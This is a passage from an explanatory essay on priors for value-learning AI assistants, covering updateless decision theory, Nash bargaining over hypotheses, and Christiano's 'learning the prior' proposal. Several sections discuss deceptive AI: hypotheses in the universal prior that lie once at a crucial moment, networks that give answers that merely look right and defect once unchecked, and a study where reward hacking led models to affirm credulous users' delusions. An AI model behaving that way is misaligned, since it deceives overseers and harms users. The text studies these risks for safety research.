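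One commenter objected that Omega's action depends on the assistant's policy, so a proof of what Omega does is also a proof of what the assistant does, which leaves the assistant nothing to decide. The commenter argued that a value learner with a good decision theory could get the $500 too if its prior didn't include the proof.

Demski replied that the assistant may not recognise that the proof settles what the assistant itself will do, especially if Omega reasons from different axioms. The assistant can be certain of the prediction while still uncertain what it will do. Once it is certain of the prediction, it must assign the prediction the same probability whichever action it considers, so its choice seems to affect only how much of a fixed sum it takes.

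This answers the first part of the objection but largely concedes the second. The value learner loses money because somebody gave it too much knowledge to start with. Removing that one proof would help if the assistant still knew enough to understand the game. Demski calls this the problem of constructing a "thin prior". If the prior is too thin, the assistant can't work out what its policies would lead to and behaves absurdly.

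### Bargains with improbable worlds

A developer could avoid giving the assistant too much knowledge by starting it with the universal prior, which covers every computable hypothesis and favours simple ones. But this prior gives some probability to many strange worlds, and it may make a few of them more probable than ours. *Policy Alignment* describes a hypothetical world whose inhabitants offer to pursue U_H there if the assistant pursues their alien values on Earth.

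Suppose the prior gives the alien world a probability of 0.002 and ours 0.001, and U_H could gain 10 in either. Serving the principal on Earth is worth 0.001 × 10 = 0.01, while accepting the bargain is worth 0.002 × 10 = 0.02. An updateless assistant therefore serves the aliens, even if it has overwhelming evidence that it is on Earth, because it ranks policies by the prior. An assistant that updated would stop caring about the bargain once it had ruled out the alien world.

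Even the case for paying Omega depends on the prior containing no worlds that reward updating. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski 2024) describes an agent whose prior gives a 50% chance to Lizard World, where lizards reward anyone whose policy is to update in the ordinary way. Paying Omega on Earth would forfeit that reward. If the agent gives the other 50% to playing Nesov's game on Earth, it refuses to pay Omega whenever the lizards' reward is worth more than $4,950, even after it learns that it lives on Earth.

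The bargains in these odd worlds may cancel out. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* answered No-mega with MetaOmega, who rewards exactly the people No-mega doesn't. But the bargains would have to cancel almost exactly, because even a small imbalance could outweigh what happens in our world, which is so improbable under the universal prior.

Demski suggests that the human prior is the right one to be updateless about. It doesn't include the millionth digit of pi or the proof about Omega, and most people give very little weight to bargaining lizards. If the assistant uses P_H, it makes a deal with another world only if its principal would approve. This is the best argument for P_H that doesn't depend on who should make the final decision, because it gives a reason to prefer P_H to a much better-informed prior. It applies mainly when someone predicts the assistant or bargains with it across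 possible worlds, and nobody does either in the dispute about the untested plan.

### A prior worth revising

In the comments on *Policy Alignment*, Dai replied that he was very confused about what his own prior should be, and would gladly change it if someone gave him the answers to various philosophical problems. His current prior might contain nothing he would want an AI to learn and use uncritically.

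Demski's first answer was that P_H already allows for this. Someone who expects good philosophical arguments to change their mind will favour a policy that responds to such arguments, and perhaps one that spends much computing power looking for them. But Demski added that policy alignment was only as convincing as updateless choice, which Demski did not find entirely convincing. It is unclear that a person should think their present prior contains anything useful that deserves to be locked in forever.

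The first answer covers only the revisions a principal can anticipate, because a principal can't choose a response to a hypothesis they have never thought of. Macé, Clifton and Kollin propose a way to handle such cases in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023). They worry that early AI systems might rush into commitments before thinking of everything relevant, because in some conflicts the first party to commit wins.

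Macé and colleagues use the example of a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Alice plays against a predictor who knows her policy and moves first, and she sees its move before making her own. She loses 10 if they crash, 1 if she swerves, and nothing if only the predictor swerves. A normal predictor swerves if Alice's policy is to keep going whatever happens, so she commits to that policy. It hasn't occurred to her that some predictors, which the paper calls crazy, keep going no matter what.

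Then the predictor keeps going, and Alice thinks of this possibility. If she is closed-minded, she sticks to her commitment and they crash. If she is open-minded, she asks what probability she should have given to crazy predictors at the start, and follows the policy that looks best under that revised prior. If that probability is c, never swerving is worth −10c and swerving when the predictor keeps going is worth −1, so she swerves if c is above 1/10.

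Alice remains updateless because she uses the probability she should have started with and doesn't raise it in response to what she has just seen. If she settles on 0.05, she keeps going, even though the predictor has just done something that a normal predictor facing her policy would not do.

Open-mindedness makes Alice exploitable. A normal predictor who foresees that she will revise her prior and swerve can keep going to make her think of crazy predictors. She then loses 1 to an opponent who would have backed down if she had been closed-minded. Macé and colleagues also define a version of open-mindedness in which the agent doesn't revise its policy when doing so would make it exploitable, but that agent crashes into crazy predictors. Macé and colleagues prefer the exploitable version because its policy is the best by the prior that Alice now thinks she should have had.

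One commenter on *Open-minded updatelessness* argued that being able to revoke a commitment gives up the advantage of making it, and that Alice should have allowed for her model being wrong. Macé and colleagues agreed that she should include a catch-all hypothesis that none of her specific hypotheses is true. But this wouldn't settle what she should do once she discovered a specific possibility that the catch-all covered.

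Many philosophers think that ordinary Bayesian theory can't accommodate such discoveries without defective catch-all propositions. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson argues that this is a mistake and that the theory handles them particularly well.

Another commenter thought the race to commit would start again, because agents could deliberately behave in unexpected ways to make others revise their priors and give in. The reply was that others can exploit an open-minded agent only by making it aware of things it would have wanted to know from the start, which leaves it no worse off than if it had been fully aware all along. This is reassuring about honest discoveries but less so about threats, since the agent may be fully aware of a threat and still wish others had known it would never give in. The proposal also doesn't determine how to set the revised prior, so an assistant using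 it on a principal's behalf would still have to learn how the principal would set one.

### Letting old evidence count

Demski's 2024 defence of open-mindedness starts with a repeated version of Nesov's game. Every week, Omega asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss, and it would have given $10,000 every week if the coin had landed heads. An updateless agent pays forever, because its prior still gives heads a probability of one half. Demski expects that many readers would feel foolish paying by the hundredth week.

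One remedy is a condition that Demski calls Eventual Learning. At time t, the agent chooses the policy that is best according to P_f(t), the prior updated on everything it had learned by time f(t). The time f(t) can lag behind t but must grow without limit. In week 100, for example, the agent might judge policies by the beliefs it held in week 50. It can still be updateless about recent events, but it eventually updates on each fact it learns, including the result of the toss, and stops paying.

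Demski uses this to show that updateless choice can conflict with learning, but does not endorse it as a rule. An imaginary critic in the post objects that an agent that updates has a reason to rewrite itself to stop updating. Demski answers that nobody has proved that updateless agents wouldn't rewrite themselves too. A commenter argued more bluntly that no agent can be perfectly updateless and also learn.

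The same conflict arises when an assistant has to learn its principal's prior. Suppose its developers have narrowed P_H to two candidates, P1 and P2, and the assistant will be able to tell which is right. If P1 is right, acting on an even mixture of the two could be catastrophic by the principal's standards. Even Demski's critic wants the assistant to update on this question. However, an updateless assistant might do so without any special rule, because "find out which prior is the principal's and then use it" is itself a policy it could choose.

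### Puppies and rainbows

*Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025) examines when an updateless assistant would choose to learn. Its example concerns uncertainty about values, but Demski believes the argument carries over to uncertainty about the correct prior. Developers know that people value either puppies or rainbows, and think each equally likely. Filling the universe with puppies is worth 90 if people value puppies, and filling it with rainbows is worth 100 if they value rainbows. Anything else is worth 0. Within three seconds of being switched on, the assistant can tell which one people value.

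| Policy | Each hypothesis values only its own world | Each hypothesis values both worlds equally |
|---|---|---|
| always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| make what people don't value | 0 | 95 |
| make what people value | 95 | 95 |

In the first column, the assistant learns what people value and provides it, which scores 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 100 = 95. The second column gives the scores if both hypotheses are "nosy neighbors", Demski's term for values that extend to what happens in other possible worlds. If people value puppies, they also care how many puppies the assistant would have made if they had valued rainbows. Always making rainbows now scores 0.5 × (100 + 100) = 100 and beats learning.

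These scores depend on measuring both kinds of value on the same scale. If filling a universe with what people value counts as 100 under either hypothesis, all four policies score 100 in the second column. But whatever the scales and the prior, the learning policy's score in that column is the average of the scores for always making puppies and always making rainbows, so it can never exceed both.

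The problem can arise even if people care less about other worlds than this. Suppose that, under each hypothesis, the other world has a weight of k, compared with 1 for the hypothesis's own world. Always making rainbows then scores 50(1 + k), which is more than 95 if k is above 0.9. If rainbows were worth 1,000 instead of 100, a k above 0.09 would be enough. An updateless assistant is therefore most likely to ignore what it learns when one hypothesis has much more at stake than the other.

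Demski argues that caring about merely possible worlds is hard to rule out, even though it sounds eccentric. One world can contain facts about another, for instance if someone in it runs a detailed simulation of the other. Anyone who cares about patterns in mathematics, wherever they occur, already has values of this kind. A developer could assign zero probability to all hypotheses that include such values, but humans may hold some of them.

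### Bargaining between the hypotheses

Demski proposes to treat the hypotheses as parties to a negotiation. In the Nash bargaining solution, the parties choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over what each would get without an agreement. In *Geometric UDT*, the fallback is π_b, the policy of an agent that updates in the ordinary way. The assistant chooses the policy π that maximises

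Π_i [E(U | H_i, π) − E(U | H_i, π_b)]

where each H_i is a hypothesis and Π_i means multiplying over all of them.

With nosy neighbours, the fallback gives the puppy hypothesis 90 and the rainbow hypothesis 100. Always making rainbows would reduce the puppy hypothesis to 0, so it isn't an acceptable bargain. No trade is possible here because any change that produces more rainbows produces fewer puppies, so the assistant does what people in its world value.

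Trade can help if the worlds are suited to making different things. Suppose the assistant could make puppies worth 30 in the puppy world and 100 in the rainbow world, and rainbows worth 100 in the puppy world and 30 in the rainbow world. The fallback gives each hypothesis 30. If the assistant makes rainbows in the puppy world and puppies in the rainbow world, each hypothesis gets 100, and the product of their gains over the fallback is 70 × 70 = 4,900.

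The product also removes the need for a common scale. Doubling the utilities of one hypothesis doubles the product for every policy, so the best policy stays the same. That policy still maximises expected utility under some prior, but this "fair" prior comes out of the bargaining and can differ from the developers' honest one.

Bargaining can also limit the payments to Omega. In a sketch from Demski's 2024 post, a person with $500 will receive five requests for $100, all based on one coin toss. Paying twice leaves $300 after tails and $20,500 after heads. The product of these two amounts is larger than for any other number of payments. Maximising expected money would mean paying all five times and having nothing left after tails.

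One commenter on *Geometric UDT* thought that always making rainbows was correct if both hypotheses were nosy, because the assistant would then have no reason to care which world it was in, and rainbows take fewer resources to make. Demski agreed that this would be right if people really wanted an even split between puppies and rainbows. But if people have definite values and just don't know what they are, Demski argued, always making rainbows risks an avoidable catastrophe, and bargaining is better by their true values, whatever those are.

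That claim is too strong. If the assistant accepts only policies with no losers, bargaining never does worse than updating under any hypothesis. But people who value rainbows in both worlds would get only 100 from the bargain, compared with 200 from an assistant that always made rainbows. Bargaining protects people from having their values ignored, but it lowers the expected score under the developers' honest prior. Someone who cares only about that score has no reason to accept this trade-off.

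Another commenter suggested a simpler fix. Developers could give the assistant the goal of matching what people value in its own world, instead of a goal that covers every world. The assistant would then learn as intended, but it would ignore any concern people have for other worlds.

A commenter noted that the formula multiplies two losses into a positive number, so a policy that loses 10 under each of two hypotheses would score 100 and beat one that gains 5 under each. The assistant can avoid this by considering only policies that don't lose under any hypothesis.

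Hypotheses with exactly opposite values are harder to deal with. Whatever one gains, the other loses, so an acceptable policy can't benefit either. Both gains are then zero, which makes the whole product zero however much the policy would benefit the other hypotheses. A single such pair makes the assistant indifferent between the fallback and every acceptable improvement on it. Machine learning often produces sets of hypotheses so broad that every utility function has its opposite, which would leave no acceptable improvements. Demski suggests requiring only that a policy be good for a "winning coalition" of hypotheses that very probably includes actual human values, but developers would have to choose that coalition before they knew what those values were.

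## Giving a learning system human priors

Demski's suggestion that an assistant should be updateless about the human prior assumes that developers can give the assistant that prior. AI developers today don't usually write down a prior. They train a neural network, a formula with a huge number of adjustable weights, by changing the weights in small steps until the outputs fit a set of examples. The trained network still has something like a prior, but it differs from a person's.

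### What a network favours before the data decide

Countless functions fit any finite set of examples. A network's design and training procedure influence which one it learns. The procedure may favour small weights, for example, or functions that are easy to reach in small steps. Researchers call this tendency an inductive bias. It acts as a prior because it favours some explanations over others that fit the data equally well, even though nobody has expressed it in probabilities.

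Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, gives an example in which every husky in the training photographs is standing on snow, but the photographs the system must label later include huskies on grass. A network can fit the training labels by detecting white pixels just as well as by recognising the dog.

A very small model shows how this can happen. Suppose the other dogs in the training photographs all stand on grass, and the model uses two measurements. The ground counts as 3 for snow and −3 for grass, and the dog's shape counts as 1 if it looks like a wolf and −1 if it doesn't. The model multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds the results, and it is trained to output 1 for a husky and −1 for any other dog. Weights of 0 for the ground and 1 for the shape would do this perfectly. But if gradient descent, the usual training procedure, starts from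 zero, it finds the smallest weights that fit, which are 0.3 for the ground and 0.1 for the shape. A husky on grass then scores −0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8, so the model classifies it as another breed.

People would find this rule absurd even if they had never seen a husky, because they expect a breed's name to describe the dog, not the ground. The same difference in expectations could explain the dispute over the plan. The assistant thinks the plan resembles earlier successes, but the resemblance might be in something the principal would consider irrelevant, such as which office filed the report.

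Language models also generalise in unexpected ways. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) reviews work in which training models on a narrow task made them broadly misaligned, and training them to make risky bets changed the probability they gave to the word "risky" in descriptions of such behaviour. *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?* (2020) argues that more human-like inductive biases would help models learn from less data and rely less on superficial patterns.

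More data can also correct a bad bias. A few photographs of huskies on grass would fix the small model. But an assistant will often have to make predictions about situations for which nobody has labelled examples, and in those situations its bias determines what it predicts.

### Agents inside the universal prior

If the trouble is that a network favours the wrong explanations, one might try to start from a prior that leaves nothing out. Ray Solomonoff's universal prior considers every program that could have produced the observations. A program p that is ℓ(p) bits long has a weight of 2^(−ℓ(p)), and the probability of observing a sequence x is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x:

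M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so simple explanations count for much more than complicated ones. For any computable prior Q, there is a constant c above zero such that the universal prior M satisfies M(x) > c · Q(x) for every x. So given enough data, no computable prior can do much better than the universal one. Nobody can compute the universal prior, but theorists use it as a model of ideal learning.

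Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has argued that the universal prior's predictions could be manipulated by agents inside its hypotheses. Some of these hypotheses are programs that simulate whole universes, and some of those universes would contain intelligent beings. If such beings worked out that someone elsewhere was using the universal prior to make important decisions, they could make their universe's output match that person's observations. They could then output a false prediction at a crucial moment to serve their own ends.

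Christiano thinks a program like this may be shorter than one that simply describes our world. Suppose the laws of physics take 100 bits to specify, and picking out one camera's data from everything in the universe takes another 200. The direct explanation of the data is then 300 bits long. The agents' universe also takes 100 bits, and specifying where to read its output takes 80. The agents can consider only places where someone relies on the universal prior for something important, so picking out the camera takes them only 100 bits. Their explanation is therefore 280 bits long and starts with 2^20, or about a million, times the weight of the direct one. Both explanations predict every observation correctly until the agents choose to lie, so no evidence before then changes these odds.

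These figures are invented, and nobody knows whether the saving is real. But if it is, the guarantee gives little protection, because it limits only the total error over all the data, and the agents need to deceive the predictor only once.

The most obvious reply is that real predictors have too little computing power to simulate universes. That makes the literal story unlikely, but Christiano expects a milder version in neural networks, where the simplest program that predicts well may be one that reasons its way to good predictions because they serve some goal of its own. Another reply is to have the predictor compare several hypotheses and ask a person when their predictions differ. With the odds above, however, it would have to keep considering hypotheses a million times less probable than the leading one, and would probably ask many unnecessary questions.

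Christiano's preferred answer is to give the predictor a better prior. If the predictor also assumed that its data came from somewhere important, the direct explanation would need only 100 bits to pick out the camera. It would then take 200 bits in total, compared with 280 for the agents, so the agents would lose their advantage. Christiano thinks it seems absurd to conclude that the world is the dream of a rational agent because there is no reason to expect the agent's prior to give the real world a higher probability than the right prior does.

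One commenter objected that people can't have good instincts about this, because natural selection had no evidence to work with. Christiano replied that the same is true of mathematics and philosophy, yet people do better than chance at both. Another commenter thought people reject the conclusion mainly because it sounds like something a crazy person would say. If so, the human prior may be no better here, and copying it would protect an assistant only to the extent that people's reluctance to believe strange things is reliable.

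### Why a wrong prior might be dangerous

A system with a bad prior needs more data. Christiano argued in 2020 that this matters for safety because it hinders some goals more than others. If it affected safe and unsafe systems equally, it wouldn't matter much for safety.

Suppose one AI has to maximise an account's balance at the end of the year, and another has to make sure that a town's people are really better off in thirty years. Developers can check the first AI's predictions about the balance and train it until those predictions are accurate. They can't check predictions about the town for decades, if ever, so they can reward only the answers that seem right to them. As *Notes on Learning the Prior* explains, giving whatever answer will look best to the people in charge may be a much simpler policy than giving the true one. A network biased towards simple functions could therefore learn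 to give the answers that look best.

The AI that wants money would then plan well, while the AI that cares about the town would plan badly in the matters it cares about. AIs with goals that people can check would tend to gain more influence than others. Learning U_H perfectly would not help, because a value learner's P_A would be least reliable about many of the outcomes that U_H rates most highly.

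Some evidence suggests that models tend to copy their teachers' mistakes when this is easy. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) describes experiments in which researchers trained strong models on labels from weaker ones. They measured how far each student closed the gap between its weak teacher and a strong model trained on correct labels. If the weak model scores 60% and the strong one could score 80%, a student that scores 64% has recovered 0.2 of the gap, which is about what the researchers found on their ordinary tasks. When they made the weak labels trivially easy to imitate, the average fell to 0.002. Adding a training term that encourages the student to trust its own confident predictions raised the figure to about 0.8 on the ordinary tasks, but only to an average of 0.046 when imitation was easy, with wide variation between tasks.

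This test was deliberately extreme and used models in place of human teachers. But very capable AI systems may be able to imitate people easily, so it is a fair test of the case that worries Christiano.

Christiano's other concern is deception. Many goals give a system a reason to predict accurately while people are checking. Some of these goals may be simpler to specify than "predict accurately", so training could produce a system that has one of them and stops cooperating once people can no longer check its predictions. Christiano said it was unclear how serious either problem would be in practice.

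### Learning the prior

In *Learning the prior*, Christiano (2020) proposed a way for people to control how a system generalises. Let D be a set of past cases x with known answers y, and let D* be a set of new cases that need answers. D might contain forecasting questions from the last few years, and D* questions about the next ten years.

If both sets are small, no machine learning is necessary, because a person can study D and then answer each question in D*. If only D* is large, the person can answer a random sample of it, and developers can train a network to predict the person's answers to the rest. The network then only has to answer questions like those it was trained on. The person still does the generalizing from past to future, where a strange prior does the most harm.

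The hard case is when D is too large for anyone to study. Christiano's solution is to summarise its lessons in a text z, which might contain background facts, rules of thumb and estimates of important quantities. The procedure is as follows:

1. People judge how plausible various texts z are before looking at D. A network learns to predict these judgments.
2. People estimate how likely an answer y is for a single case x, assuming that z is true. Another network learns to predict these estimates.
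3. The system searches for the text z* that scores highest on the formula below.
4. People read z* and use it to answer a random sample of D*. A final network learns to predict their answers and handles the rest.

z* = argmax_z [ log P_H(z) + Σ log P_H(y | x, z) ]

The sum covers every case in D. Adding log probabilities multiplies the probabilities, so this is Bayes' rule applied to texts, with the person's own prior and likelihoods. It assumes that the answers to different cases are independent given z. Nobody has to think about more than one case at a time, but the result is meant to approximate what the person would have believed after studying all of D.

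This is the same quantity an assistant needs to sort out its disputes with a principal. Conditioning P_H on everything the assistant has seen is easy in an example with one test result, but an assistant may have seen billions of records that its principal will never read.

### Huskies on grass

Barnes's dog example shows how the human prior can prevent a mistake. Suppose D contains 100 photographs, with every husky on snow and every other dog on grass. The search compares two texts. The first is an instruction to label a dog a husky if the ground is mostly white. The second describes a husky as a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. People label the photographs slightly less accurately with the second, because some other breeds also look like wolves.

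| | "The ground is white" | "A fluffy, wolf-like dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Person's prior for the text | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Log of the prior | −11.5 | −4.6 |
| Probability given to each correct label | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Log likelihood of all 100 labels | −1.0 | −5.1 |
| Total | −12.5 | −9.7 |

The description is preferred to the shortcut even though the shortcut fits the data better. People who use the description will still assign a probability of about 0.95 that a husky on grass is a husky, whereas people who followed the shortcut would assign 0.01.

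But the prior counts once, and every photograph adds to the likelihood. The shortcut gains about 0.04 on the description with each photograph, so it takes the lead after 168. In a large dataset, the human prior can protect people from a shortcut only if the search also finds a sensible text that fits almost as well. A longer description that distinguishes huskies from similar breeds might fit that well. If it gave each label a probability of 0.99, as the shortcut does, and people thought it had one chance in a thousand of being right, more photographs would not reduce its lead of 4.6 over the shortcut.

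Barnes calls this approach imitative generalisation, because the system imitates the way people generalise. In Barnes's version, people compare pairs of texts or answers, since it would be unreasonable to ask them for exact probabilities. As the search moves to new texts, developers collect new judgments and retrain the networks, so that the networks never have to extrapolate to texts unlike the ones people have judged. Barnes describes the approach as more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

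The proposed system chooses z by how well people predict when they use it, so a pleasant explanation that doesn't help anyone predict D scores badly. Asking a network to explain its predictions lacks this check, because the network can give people a more plausible reason than the one behind its prediction.

### Texts too large to read

A few pages of notes can hardly contain everything a large network learns from billions of examples. If z has to be short, the system may predict no better than a well-briefed person, and developers who want better predictions will train a network on D directly. Christiano suggested that z might be as large as a library.

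People would then need help to use it. In amplification, a person answers a hard question by delegating smaller parts of it to AI systems trained to act as the person would. In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge. For example, they might debate what to predict about a photograph if everything in z were true, quoting only the few passages that matter.

Language may also be a poor format for z. Barnes points out that a blind person who had to label photographs from written instructions alone would need an enormous text about how to process pixels. z could instead be a neural network with notes that explain what its parts do, such as "this part detects pointed ears". The person then has to use their prior to judge whether the notes are true. Someone could label the snow detector "husky detector" without making the network any worse on D, and a person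 would catch this only by noticing that the "husky detector" ignores ears, tails and fur.

This version resembles Microscope AI, a proposal in which people study what a trained network has learned and apply that knowledge themselves instead of using the network directly. Both need a form of the network's knowledge that people can understand, and nobody knows whether one always exists. Christiano originally imagined a z much bigger than a neural network, with another network to produce parts of it on request. About a year later, he came to think that z would have to reflect the structure of the ordinary, unaligned network. If so, most of the difficulty lies in interpreting networks, and learning the prior doesn't avoid it.

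### How probable is a library?

Using a huge text may be easier than judging it. A person labeling a photograph of a dog needs only the passages about dogs that look like it, but someone estimating P_H(z) has to judge how likely the whole text is to be true. A thousand independent statements that are each 99% likely to be true have only about a 0.00004 chance of all being true. So even an excellent text may have a tiny prior, and what matters is how that prior compares with those of other texts.

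Real statements are rarely independent, which makes the calculation much harder. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, raised this problem in notes that appear in *Learning the smooth prior* (Irving, Shah and Hubinger, 2022). Suppose z contains four versions of the claim that a husky is a big, fluffy dog like a wolf, each with a probability of 0.9. If one is true, the others almost certainly are too, so the probability that all four are true is still about 0.9. Adding the unrelated claim that tomatoes are usually red, also at 0.9, reduces the joint probability to about 0.8.

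A person can see this at once when there are five sentences. But a network that generates z can produce a range of statements running from huskies to tomatoes, each only slightly different from the last. Every statement then depends on many others, and there is no natural place to divide them into separate groups.

Treating near-copies of a sentence as independent can reverse the choice between two texts. In the husky example, the description beats the shortcut by 2.8. Suppose the search adds to the description thirty near-copies of a sentence that has a probability of 0.9. The correct penalty for all thirty is the logarithm of 0.9, or about −0.1. A judge who treats them as independent subtracts about 3.2 instead, so the shortcut wins.

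Irving hoped that people might be able to work out the probability of the whole text from the probabilities of small groups of statements. *Notes on Learning the Prior* uses a four-sided die to show that this can't be exactly right. In one such example, one person claims that the die will land on 1 or 2, that it will land on 1 or 3, and that it will land on 1 or 4. Another claims that it will land on 1 or 2, on 1 or 3, and on 2 or 3. Each claim has a probability of 1/2, and any two claims by the same person have a 1/4 chance of both being true, so checking pairs can't distinguish the two sets of claims. But the first person's three claims are all true if the die lands on 1, which has a probability of 1/4, while the second person's can never all be true.

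Rohin Shah thought that an ordinary debate might solve the problem. The two debaters would keep halving the text until they disagreed about a single sentence, which a person could judge. Irving answered that the probability of that sentence depends on the rest of the text, so the debate works only if a few other sentences are enough to settle it. Shah thought the debaters could quote the rest of the text as they would any other large resource. Neither could say what the resulting arguments would look like, and Irving took this as evidence that a workable method might not exist, or at least would take work to find.

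Irving didn't think a slightly false assumption would necessarily be fatal. Computers round off numbers, but in a well-designed calculation even a very clever adversary can't find inputs that make the rounding errors large. If researchers understood how far the assumption about small groups could mislead people, they could leave a safety margin. Shah worried that more capable systems would find more of the cases in which the assumption fails.

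Large bodies of belief can also hide contradictions. In an example Irving takes from the economist Tyler Cowen, a system might recommend both a fiscal stimulus, which supposedly makes sense only if supply responds strongly to prices, and a higher minimum wage, which supposedly makes sense only if it doesn't. Someone who asks about each policy separately won't notice the conflict. Evan Hubinger suggests letting a debater point out that its opponent would have said something inconsistent in a different debate. This works if the contradiction is simple enough to show to a person, but some contradictions may be spread over too many statements to show this way.

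### Would a human prior make the system safe?

Even if all of this worked, people would supply only part of the system's generalisation. The final network is trained on human answers to a random sample of D* and has to predict the rest, and networks of different designs would predict them slightly differently. Christiano accepts this, and agrees that an image classifier trained this way would still be vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are small changes to a picture that people would ignore but that cause a network to misclassify it.

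Random sampling shows that the final network is good on average, but it can miss rare disasters. A commenter on Christiano's post imagined a network that trains on N answers, gives 10N more after deployment, and has a 1/(10N) chance of making a catastrophic choice each time. It would get through training without a catastrophe about 90% of the time, but would have about a 63% chance of causing at least one after deployment. Christiano replied that other methods would have to deal with rare failures. Learning the prior is meant to let people tell good answers from bad ones, which those methods also need.

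Another commenter thought this approach was circular. If ordinary training can produce a network secretly pursuing its own goals, developers can't safely use ordinary training to learn a better prior. The network could pass on a prior that looks harmless but fails when it matters most. Retraining the networks as the search proceeds doesn't remove this worry, because a deceptive network would give good answers as long as people were checking.

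Shah wrote in his newsletter that the method gives a system an incentive to generalise as people do, but that the system might still seek power and imitate human answers only to get it. He concluded that developers need some other way to prevent hidden goals. That solution might also solve the problem of unsafe priors, in which case developers might never need this much harder method.

Shah's argument is a good reason not to rely on learning the prior as a defence against deception, but it is a weaker objection to Christiano's point about goals that people can't check. A network with no hidden goals could still label huskies by the snow, or answer questions about the distant future with whatever sounded right to its trainers. *Notes on Learning the Prior* also finds that the proposal does little about hidden goals, but leaves open whether it helps with questions nobody can check.

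### Small systems that use parts of the idea

According to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Barnes said on a podcast that the researchers had nothing in mind "that actually seems like it would work". But some smaller systems contain several of the same parts. Ellis (2023) built one in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* to model how people learn concepts. A language model proposes hypotheses in plain English, a program checks how well each one fits the examples, and a prior adjusts the result. Ellis fitted the prior to human judgments so that the system would generalise as people do.

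In one task, people see a few numbers and guess which others belong with them. Suppose the examples are 16, 8, 2 and 64, drawn at random from the numbers up to 100 that follow some rule. There are seven powers of two in that range and 50 even numbers, so "powers of two" makes the examples (50/7)^4, or about 2,600, times as likely as "even numbers" does. But the rule "2, 8, 16 and 64" makes them about nine times as likely as "powers of two" does, because it allows only those four numbers. People give that rule little weight, and a system needs a prior to do the same. With a fitted prior and 50 to 100 proposed hypotheses, Ellis's system closely matched the average ratings of eight people, but it matched them much less well when the hypotheses were Python programs instead of English sentences.

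A harder task used data from 1,596 people who had tried to learn 112 concepts about coloured shapes. Ellis's system explained 81% of the variation in their answers, and its accuracy was within 3% of theirs. Fitting the prior was crucial, and the system did considerably worse when its prior came instead from the scores an ordinary language model gives to sentences, which depended too much on wording. The system also shared some human errors. When the right answer was the largest shape, but only if it was also blue, both people and the system seemed to learn "the largest blue shape".

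The fitted prior also carried over to new concepts. After fitting it on the old data, Ellis predicted that people would learn "shapes with the majority colour" after two batches of examples, which they did. For "shapes with the least common colour", the system needed four batches and people needed three. *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) extends this kind of model to learners who choose their own experiments. It also finds that hypotheses in natural language fit human behaviour better than formal ones, and fit better still if the rules can be fuzzy.

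These results make it more plausible that people's priors over simple rules can be learned from their behaviour, but they don't test the hardest steps of Christiano's proposal. A short program can check any of these concepts, and every hypothesis fits in a sentence, so nobody had to judge a hypothesis too long to read.

Recent work on prompts comes closer to storing what a system learns in text. A language model's system prompt contains standing instructions, and developers can improve the model's performance by searching for better instructions without changing its weights. Caleb Biddulph and colleagues did this in the summer of 2025 for *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, using three tasks with flawed reward functions that a model could exploit. In one task, the reward favoured agreeing with the delusions of users who trusted AI uncritically and correcting the delusions of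 users who didn't.

Models trained by reinforcement learning rarely mentioned this distinction in their written reasoning. The best prompt the search found stated it, with instructions to sort users into sceptics and believers and to tell the believers they were right. When the researchers removed such instructions from their prompts, the models generally exploited the flaws less often and did better at what the researchers actually wanted. A person who deletes an implausible or unwelcome rule does by hand what the human prior is supposed to do in Christiano's formula.

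The experiments also showed two of the difficulties that Christiano and Barnes had expected. First, in two of the three tasks, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did, perhaps because some strategies are hard to put into words. Second, some harmful instructions looked harmless. After the researchers' editing model removed the rule about believers, a leftover instruction to use jargon such as "quantum" and "surveillance" still tended to make the model endorse delusions.

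A search that optimises only for performance can also produce texts that mean little to people. *BayesPrompt* (Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the task itself, because many different prompts can produce the same answer. It samples from a posterior over prompts, and reports finding prompts that are both effective and readable. Readable English can still be nonsense. In *BayesPO* (2026), one optimised prompt for an antonym task instructs the model to translate a sentence into its opposite, then adds "I'm glad that there's no instruction to do that". It scored 75%, compared with 76% for the prompt the search started from.

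Such texts should do badly in Christiano's scheme, because z has to help a person predict, and a phrase that works only on a language model doesn't. But between human judgments, the search relies on a network that imitates a person, and *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* cites evidence that strings with no apparent meaning can carry concepts between related models. If the network responds to such strings and the person wouldn't, the search can find a z that scores well for reasons no person would recognise. Fresh human judgments therefore have to be collected repeatedly, and often enough to keep up with a search that may try thousands of texts for every one that a person reads.

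## The beliefs people have and the beliefs they ought to have

A system that learns its prior from people will learn their mistakes too. In the early 1980s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. Most of the people they asked thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy.

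Someone who recognises this mistake in their own thinking would probably not want an assistant to copy it. So an assistant designed to use a person's prior could aim for either the descriptive prior, which best fits how the person actually judges and acts, or the normative prior, which the person ought to have by standards they would endorse.

### Several repairs for one mistake

Suppose a principal gives a plan a 0.6 chance of success and a 0.8 chance of both succeeding and having the new manager's support. These figures break the basic rules of probability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* lists: no probability is negative, a logical truth has probability 1, and the probability that one of two incompatible claims is true is the sum of their probabilities. A plan that succeeds does so either with the manager's support or without it, so the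 chance of success without it would have to be 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2.

At least one figure has to change, or the assistant has to interpret it differently. In the disputed plan, success is worth 10 and failure −20, so the plan is worth trying only if its chance of success is above 2/3.

| Repair | Chance of success | Value of the plan |
|---|---|---|
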